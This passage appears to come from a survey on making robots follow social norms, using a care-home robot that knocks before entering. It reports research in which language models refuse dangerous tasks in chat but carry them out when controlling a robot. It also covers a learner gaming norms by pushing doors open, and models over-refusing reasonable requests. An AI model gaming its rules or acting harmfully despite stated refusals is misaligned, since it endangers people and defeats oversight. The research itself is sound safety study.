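Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, treat how a robot should refuse as a separate problem from whether it should. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested whether the strength of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They analysed answers from 58 people who watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check the absent student's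 wallet for money. The robot replied with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me …?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me … It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

| Request | Reply | Harshness of the reply | Liking for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Much too harsh | Fell |
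| Wallet | Question | Perhaps too mild | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | No clear change |

The evidence for the second row is very strong. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was about 89,000 for excessive harshness and 96 for the fall in liking. For harshness in the other three rows, the factors were between 1.4 and 3, which is weak evidence. The study therefore supports Jackson and colleagues' advice to err on the mild side much better than it supports their general hypothesis that strength should rise in proportion to the offence. It tested only two requests and two replies, which is too few to establish a proportion.

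If each explicit norm has a stored strength, the robot could use it to choose how firmly to object. It could ask a hurried nurse, "Are you sure I should go in without knocking?" but rebuke someone who tells it to read the resident's letters. The robot should also check the norms before it asks for clarification. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier findings that a robot's innocent questions can change people's views of what is permissible. For example, asking "Do you mean room 12 or room 14?" may suggest that walking in on either resident is acceptable.

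A robot that refuses a request can also offer an alternative. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a test in which people rate a robot that will not lift an overloaded crate but offers to fetch a dolly. The care-home robot could offer to flash a light instead of knocking. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews studies of chat systems which suggest that people find brief, unexplained refusals more frustrating than informative ones.

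### Refusing in words and obeying in action

Language models can word a refusal tactfully without a stored grade of strength, but they may refuse the wrong things. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites evidence that models decline to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. A robot using such a model might insist on knocking even after the resident had told it not to.

A more serious problem is that a model may refuse a dangerous request in conversation but carry it out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on five dangerous tasks, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and stabbing a doll. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, and 84% of requests for a plan when the prompt told them that they controlled a robot. When they actually controlled a simulated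 robot, they refused between 18% and 25% of requests, depending on the type of control.

On a real robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they chose positions for the gripper. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none of its trials on the real robot. Missing information cannot explain the whole drop, because with the same list of objects, the models often refused in text to put the can on the burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a power bank in water, but never refused in the simulation.

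Sun and colleagues used one wording per task and few trials per model, and they tested physical hazards rather than manners. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a model will knock after generating a promise to do so in conversation.

An explicit check between the language model and the motors would apply however the command arrived. But the check would need to recognise the situation, and the most common failure on the real robot was misidentifying an object. If the robot classed a doll as a bag, for example, a norm against stabbing dolls would not prevent it from stabbing the doll.

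### "From now on, knock only at night"

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) extended the shopping robot's program so that people could change its norms by speaking. "You must …" adds a norm, and "you don't have to …" removes one. A person can also test a change with "Suppose …". The program then computes the best plan under the altered norms and answers questions about what the robot would have done and which rules it would have broken. "Make it so" adopts the change.

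This program cannot handle the resident's sentence, which contains a permission for the day and a requirement for the night. She presumably means only her own room, so the right edit is to narrow N1 only for room 12 by day. But the program can only add or remove whole norms, and a person must specify a norm exactly to remove it. If she removed N1, the robot would also stop knocking at everyone else's door. The norm frames that Olson and colleagues use would suit her better, because they store each person's statement with its context.

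A new norm in this program also takes priority over all earlier ones. If the resident adds, "You must not come in at night", the new norm overrides N4, as a later prohibition could in the calculus of Olson and colleagues. "Suppose" might not reveal the danger, because it replays the situation the robot has just been in, when she had not called for help. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask which priority a new norm should have. They also suggest accepting removals only from trusted users and making some moral norms permanent, since their program does not check who is speaking.

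With a trained policy, the resident would have to wait for an engineer to retrain it. A language model has an advantage here because it can probably interpret "only at night" correctly at once, and the software can add the instruction to its prompt.

The robot might still lose the instruction after a long conversation or a restart, or apply it to other rooms. The experiments by Mayne and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues do not measure either kind of error. The robot-arm results suggest that asking a robot to repeat its instructions would prove little, because the models had the names of the objects in their prompts and acted as if they did not. To test for these errors, the staff would have to watch the robot at several doors, by day and by night, over some weeks.

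### Explicit and learned norms compared

Response time is the hardest of these qualities to compare, because no study discussed here timed both kinds of norm on the same questions. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) recommends proofs as explanations but acknowledges that proof-based methods may not suit decisions a machine must make quickly. A robot could act on a quick check and build the full explanation only when someone asks for it.

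| | Explicit norms | Learned norms |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Derived from the norms that chose the plan. People understood the full English version better than near-raw formulas (Kasenberg and colleagues). Untested on a physical robot in that study. | Helped to predict decisions in text, but 5–15% were highly misleading (Mayne and colleagues). That study did not test robots. |
| Refusal | Worked in a demonstration on a Nao (Briggs and Scheutz). Untested with users there. | Fell from 73% in text to 18–25% in control of a simulated robot (Sun and colleagues). That study did not test social norms. |
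| Correction | Worked in sample dialogues for simple norms, with exact wording needed for removal (Kasenberg and colleagues). Persistence over weeks not measured there. | Persistence and scope not measured in the studies above. |
| Response time | SONAR averaged 1.87 seconds with its rules on, using a language model as well. | The chatbot version averaged 1.53 seconds. Neither figure isolates the time spent on norms. |
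| Ease of audit | A checker found 62 faults in 233 written rules (Feng and colleagues). It cannot find faults in perception. | Tests in chat did not predict behaviour in control of a robot (Sun and colleagues). The effort of a full audit was not measured there. |

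## Explicit norms learned from people, examples and text

An explicit norm can come from a learning program as well as from a programmer. The definition requires only that a person can read the norm from a stored item, change it separately and draw conclusions from it. A program could produce that item from a survey, a staff handbook or recordings of nurses at work. A norm's form and its origin are therefore separate choices. For example, a learning program that outputs about_to_enter → O(knock) has learned an explicit norm, while an engineer who sets a penalty for entering without knocking has written an implicit one by hand.

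### Intervals that narrow as people answer

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, give every norm an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1. The lower end, α, is the support for the norm so far, 1 − β is the support against it, and the gap between α and β is the remaining uncertainty. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines uncertain evidence without needing a starting probability, so a norm that nobody has mentioned has the interval [0, 1].

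Suppose the care-home robot asks the staff whether it may enter a bedroom when the door is open. Each answer updates the interval:

- new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × (α of the answer)
- new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × (β of the answer)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the robot trusts what it has already learned. A plain yes counts as [1, 1] and a plain no as [0, 0]. With p₁ = 0.9, three answers have this effect:

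| Answer | α | β | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Yes | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| No | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The format also allows a source to leave a question open, and it can give reliable sources more weight.

For a test, Sarathy and colleagues used answers from people who had looked at photographs of scenes and judged which actions were permitted there. Two simulated agents received the answers while moving from a library into a boardroom. Agent 1 always knew which room it was in, but Agent 2 was unsure near the doorway. These are some of the results:

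| Action and place | People who said it was permitted | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, library | 100% | 0.63–1.00 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27–0.64 | 0.57–0.78 |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.69–0.91 |
| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57–0.94 | 0.45–0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21–0.57 | 0.33–0.55 |

Agent 1's intervals contain the survey figure in every case where it had data. Agent 2's intervals are narrower, and for the four actions that people judged in both rooms, six of its eight intervals miss the survey figure, some only by a small margin. Being unsure of its context made Agent 2 more certain about the norms in these cases, because it counted the answers it received near the doorway towards both rooms. Sarathy and colleagues had expected the opposite. A care-home robot that confused the lounge with a bedroom could likewise become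 confident that it may walk in without knocking.

The width of an interval shows how much evidence the robot has, and its position shows how people answered. Sarathy and colleagues say that the remaining uncertainty reflects imperfect agreement among people, but Agent 1's interval is 0.37 wide both for reading in the library, which everyone permitted, and for talking there, on which people were divided. The widths are equal because the update rule multiplies the width by p₁ for any plain answer, whether yes or no. A technician can therefore use the width and position together to tell a norm on which the staff disagree from one that the robot has hardly asked about.

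The agents learned from answers to direct questions, although the method is also meant for learning by observation. When used that way, it counts a quiet person in a library as endorsing the norm to be quiet, but the person may just have nobody to talk to. A robot also cannot fill the gaps by applying permissions from one place to another. In the companion study by Sarathy and colleagues, people accepted 75% of the permissions taken from other scenes when these were applied to a jogging path, but only 43% when they were applied to a library.

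### Teaching by correction

A robot can learn faster if people tell it what kind of mistake it has made. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, describe a method for this. They write a norm as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context, A the action and P the norm's prevalence. D_f combines the type of norm with its strength, from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. The method has four stages:

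1. Researchers survey the community about its norms. For a nursing robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people affected. The result is a "Starting Norm Base".
2. A program without a body uses these norms to plan tasks, such as taking medication to a patient's room.
3. Members of the community read the plans and correct them in a "Norm-Learning Game".
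4. The game moves to virtual reality and, once the program is reliable, to a physical robot.

Teachers can correct three kinds of mistake. The robot may have misjudged the context ("No, we aren't in the patient room"), missed a norm that applies ("Here, you also have to …"), or given a norm the wrong strength ("It's more important to …"). Each correction changes a different part of the stored norm. When SONAR saluted people because a captain's hat was lying on a table, a teacher could have corrected the context without changing the norm about respecting captains. A low reward alone does not identify which kind of mistake a trained policy made.

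The game also lets the robot propose actions that would be unacceptable in a real care home. If it proposes walking into a bedroom uninvited, the teacher objects, and the robot learns N2 without disturbing anyone.

When a teacher says that one norm matters more than another, the robot learns their order but not their exact strengths. Suppose the robot gives entering through an open door a strength of 0.5 and announcing itself 0.3, and a teacher says that announcing itself matters more. The robot could change the strengths to 0.5 and 0.51 respectively, or to 0.1 and 0.9. The choice matters if announcing itself conflicts with a third norm of strength 0.6, which outweighs 0.51 but not 0.9. Teachers can narrow the range with graded words such as "required", but someone still has to assign numbers to those words.

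Malle and colleagues also propose treating efficiency as a norm, with a mild strength such as 0.3. In the earlier example of the cold meals, increasing the penalty for delay stopped the robot from knocking without any notice. Under this proposal, the manager would see "be efficient" in the same list as N1 and could question its strength. A high enough strength could still override N1, but she would at least be able to see the change.

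The 2020 paper supports the method with surveys of how people list and recognise norms. It leaves a full test of the teaching method to later work, so it does not show how many corrections a robot needs or whether the robot's norms improve. In the first version of the game, the teacher also tells the robot where it is, so success would show that the robot can learn norms for a context, but not that it can recognise the context through its camera.

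### Many rules fit the same behaviour

Observation takes less of people's time, but the evidence is ambiguous. Malle and colleagues (2019) gave the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only queueing follows a norm. An observer can look for further clues. Queueing is more uniform than eating, and people do it even though everyone would rather order at once. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposes that people understand norms as influences that everyone in a social context shares, alongside each person's own desires. If one carer lingers by the linen cupboard and all of them knock, knocking is the better candidate for a norm. Shared behaviour is not a reliable clue when everybody wants the same thing, as with the ice cream.

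*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a program that turns observed behaviour into a readable formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). The program looks for formulas that are simple and explain the behaviour well. It measures how well a formula explains the behaviour by a violation cost, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, but here the cost is the fewest time steps that the program must leave out to make the formula true. If a nurse forgets to knock once in a hundred visits, N1 therefore has a low cost, whereas a true-or-false test would reject it.

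A low cost is not enough, because a formula that is true of everything has a cost of zero. The program therefore compares each observed sequence τᵢ with the behaviour of an agent that acts at random, and tries to minimise

Σ (violation cost of τᵢ − violation cost of random behaviour)

As a simplified example of this comparison, suppose the staff knocked and entered on every recorded visit to a bedroom door. An agent acting at random would be equally likely to knock and enter, enter without knocking, knock and leave, or walk past.

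| Candidate rule | Staff visits that break it | Random visits that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 0% | 0% |
| Do not go in without knocking | 0% | 25% |
| Knock at every door | 0% | 50% |
| Knock at every door and go in | 0% | 75% |

The comparison eliminates the empty rule, but the rule that best distinguishes staff behaviour from random behaviour would send the robot into every bedroom it passed. Preferring simpler formulas doesn't reliably prevent this, since "knock at every door" is at least as simple as N1. Recordings of staff walking past doors would rule out the last two candidates, so the recordings need to include occasions when nothing of interest happened.

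The number of candidates also grows quickly with the number of events. Five events allow 20 rules of the form "a before b", which can form more than a million sets, some of them inconsistent. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) names the large number of possible formulas as a key challenge in inferring LTL specifications. Building specifications from simple templates narrows the search and makes them easier to interpret, but the program can then find only norms that fit a template.

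Prohibitions are the hardest norms to learn by watching because, as Malle and colleagues point out, there is usually nothing to see when people obey one. Disapproval of a violation would reveal the prohibition, but people seldom express disapproval where nearly everyone behaves well, and those are the places where one would want a robot to learn. A program that compares people's behaviour with random behaviour can also infer prohibitions that don't exist. If the random agent sometimes sang in the corridor and the staff never did, the rule "never sing" would score well, even though the staff may never have thought about singing.

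Kasenberg and Scheutz used genetic programming to search for formulas, repeatedly altering and recombining the better candidates. They demonstrated the method in two simple domains. The learned formula is readable, so a care-home manager could reject "knock at every door and go in" before a robot followed it. But the formula's score measures only how well it fits the recorded behaviour, not whether anyone demands that behaviour. The score is also reliable only if the program has labelled events such as "knock" correctly.

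### From sentences to formulas

People have already put many norms into words, in handbooks, notices and requests from relatives. A large language model (LLM) can translate them into logic, as in VeriPlan, and a user can check the result before the robot relies on it. The sentence "Knock before you go in" shows several ways in which a translation can go wrong:

- **Wrong relation:** G(knock → F enter) requires the robot to go in eventually after every knock, even if nobody invites it.
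- **Wrong scope:** ¬enter W knock does not start afresh at each visit.
- **Wrong symbol:** the formula has the right structure but uses "door_open" where it needs "enter", so the robot must knock before a door opens.
- **Missing exception:** the formula leaves out calls for help, which the author of the handbook took for granted.

Software catches some of these errors more easily than others. A parser rejects a formula with a missing bracket. A conflict checker could find the wrong relation, because a knock followed by silence would require the robot to enter and N2 would forbid it. The checker would miss the mistake about scope, which conflicts with nothing. To find it, the program could show the manager a sequence of events, such as a knock at nine and an entry without knocking at four, and ask whether the robot behaved properly. A sequence of events is easier to judge than a formula. Such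 questions would also help to choose between the candidate rules that fit the nurses' behaviour.

Small error rates also add up over many rules. A hypothetical model that translated 95% of rules correctly, with independent mistakes, would get all of N1 to N5 right about 77% of the time, but would get a full set of 50 rules right only about 8% of the time. A system that translates a whole handbook therefore needs a check on each rule.

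Some of the difficulty remains even when the logic is correct, because the robot needs to know what the words refer to. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured this with a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine cells. One rule made the centre cell off limits. The rule does not settle whether the cube is "in" the cell when its centre is inside or when any part of it is, or whether passing through counts. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under four readings:

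| Reading of "in the centre cell" | Runs that complied |
|---|---|
| The cube's centre, where it comes to rest | 97.8% |
| The cube's centre, anywhere on its path | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube, where it comes to rest | 83.3% |
| Any part of the cube, anywhere on its path | 65.5% |

All four translations are reasonable, yet the share of runs that comply differs by 32 percentage points. The same question arises for N2 when a robot reaches through a doorway to put down a tray. Whoever writes the norm should also record which reading they meant, as Waldner and colleagues recommend.

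### Rules that stay in ordinary language

Google DeepMind's robot constitutions (2025) are rules that guide the model controlling a robot, written in ordinary language rather than translated into logic. Like a norm in a prompt, a constitution meets two of the three conditions for an explicit norm. It can also contain rules that are hard to formalise, such as "be considerate". The model must then infer what such a rule requires in a particular situation, for example when the robot finds a resident crying.

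If the rules are not written in logic, however, only the model can draw conclusions from them. Suppose a constitution contained both N2 and N4. A capable model would probably enter when a resident called for help, and the tests with ambiguous mugs suggest that large models follow stated norms well in text. But nobody could prove that the model would follow the rules in every situation they cover. A checker like the one that found 62 faults in 233 SLEEC rules needs formulas, so staff would have to look for conflicts by reading the rules or trying out cases. The robot's explanations might also misrepresent how it reached its decisions, because no separate step applies the rules one by one.

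One compromise would be to keep the constitution for judgements of tact and also encode the few strict norms, such as N4, in logic. The staff would then have to keep two versions of N4 consistent.

### Fixed rules, trained behaviour

Engineers can also leave the norms as they are and train the robot to follow them. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) does this with a "bolt", named after a device in Star Wars that limits what a droid can do. The bolt is a set of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a temporal formula and rᵢ is a reward the robot receives when its behaviour satisfies φᵢ. The formulas use a version of LTL for finite sequences, which suits tasks that end.

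Their example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It already earns rewards for deliveries, and the bolt adds a rule: serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, and serve no alcohol to minors. The method has four steps:

1. Software turns each formula into an automaton, which tracks how far the robot has got in satisfying it.
2. After every action, the bolt updates the automaton from its own information about the world, such as the guests' ages.
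3. The robot receives the automaton's state as an extra input. It can then act differently towards someone who already has a drink.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total of the delivery rewards and the bolt's rewards.

The extra input solves the tea-round problem, where the right direction in the corridor depended on where the robot had been. The robot also does not need the bolt's information about ages or a formal account of how the two descriptions of the world relate. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if a learning method finds the best policy for the robot's inputs combined with the automaton's state, it has also found the best policy for the original problem with its temporal rewards.

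De Giacomo and colleagues claim only that the robot learns to conform "as much as possible", so their result does not guarantee obedience. If the robot cannot sense age, it might learn to keep beer away from the table where the children sit, but it could not recognise a child who had moved to another table. As with penalties in a planner, a large enough reward for deliveries can also outweigh the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues say that designing the bolt requires knowing the rough size of the robot's other rewards, but they do not cover how to choose the scale.

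A robot in training does not yet know what its actions will do, so it learns by trying them, including some that break the rules. This training should therefore take place in a simulator. A technician can still edit the stored rule, but the robot's behaviour does not change until someone retrains the policy.

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) reduce the work of adapting a robot to a new setting. They generate rewards automatically from the norms of their institution framework and apply the same norms in different domains. They also abstract the learned policies so that a robot can reuse part of what it has learned.

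### An adviser that decides which norms apply

A reward for each norm works badly if the norm has many exceptions. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), presents π-NoCCHIO, a system that pairs the learner with a separate reasoning program. Advisers represent people with a stake in the robot's behaviour, and each contributes arguments about whether a norm applies. The reasoning program uses these arguments to determine whether the learner has broken a norm, and the learner adjusts its policy.

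In the care home, the management's adviser might argue that N2 applies at room 12. The resident's adviser could defeat this argument by pointing to a call for help. A third argument, that the voice came from the television, would defeat the second, and N2 would apply again. The arguments form a graph that staff can inspect to see why the program treated an entry as a breach.

Writing all these arguments by hand would be slow, and Alcaraz presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. The exceptions to a norm can then be learned and remain readable. The extracted arguments depend on the cases in the data, so they might not cover a rare emergency.

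The thesis also examines norm avoidance, in which a learner games the norms instead of following them as intended. For example, it can create circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Suppose an open door counts as an invitation. A robot rewarded for delivering drinks and penalised for entering uninvited could learn to push a door open, wait a second and go in, without breaking N2 as written. To prevent this, the rule that an open door counts as an invitation needs a condition about who opened it. Alcaraz proposes and tests ways to reduce such behaviour, but lists formal guarantees as future work.

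### Legal reasoning over a learned model

A planner can respond to a changed rule without new training if it can predict what its actions will do. Waldner and colleagues built a simulated arm that uses a neural network, called a learned world model, to predict the next state of the scene from camera images and a proposed action. Additional programs, called probes, read the position of a cube and the colour of a sign from the network's internal numbers. A reasoner then applies defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions, exceptions and duties that arise after a breach.

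The rules resemble N1 to N4. The centre cell is off limits, but a green sign permits entry. When the sign is yellow, the cube must go to a yellow cell before entering the centre. If the cube is in the centre illegally, the arm must move it out, just as N3 requires the care-home robot to leave. At each step, the planner generates possible sequences of pushes and predicts where each would leave the cube.

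Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of treating a predicted violation. One version of the planner ignored it, another added a penalty, and the third discarded the plan. Each version made 400 runs. Compliance here means that no part of the cube entered the centre without permission:

| Treatment of predicted violations | Reached the goal | Complied with the rule about the centre |
|---|---|---|
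| Ignore them | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Add a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discard the plan | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Discarding plans produced the most compliance, but it left about a third of the tasks unfinished, partly because a violation could turn the sign red, after which the cube was not allowed to move.

Most of the remaining violations came from perception. By the paper's main measure, the strictest version complied in 64.7% of runs. With exact positions from the simulator in place of the model's predictions, the same rules and planner complied in 93%. The predictions were off by 3 centimetres on average, in cells 13 centimetres wide, and the worst 1% were off by at least 19 centimetres. The rules correctly allowed a push that would leave the cube in a legal cell, but the cube ended up somewhere else.

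Mistaken predictions also led the system to infer duties it did not have. The strictest version inferred 129 times that it had to move the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. If a care-home robot had the same error rate when apologising for intrusions, more than half of its apologies would be for intrusions it had not committed.

Widening the cube's assumed outline by 4 centimetres raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%, and the arm also reached its goal more often. N2 could have a similar safety margin if the robot counted a reply as an invitation only when its speech recogniser had very high confidence. N4 needs the opposite margin, with the robot responding even to a call recognised with low confidence, so a designer has to choose the margin for each norm separately.

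The system adapted quickly when the rules changed. Midway through each run of one experiment, the researchers added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the rule was added, usually with permission that the change then withdrew. In 114 of those 152 runs, the duty to leave had brought the cube to a legal cell by the next step. A robot is in much the same position when a resident invites it in and then says, "Actually, please go."

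The reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for conversation, but planning each push took 12.5 seconds, which is too slow. The system also logged every rule that applied and the facts behind it. Because the simulator recorded the cube's actual position, the researchers could use the log to tell errors of perception from errors of reasoning. In a care home, someone would have to check the robot's log against what the residents and staff had seen.
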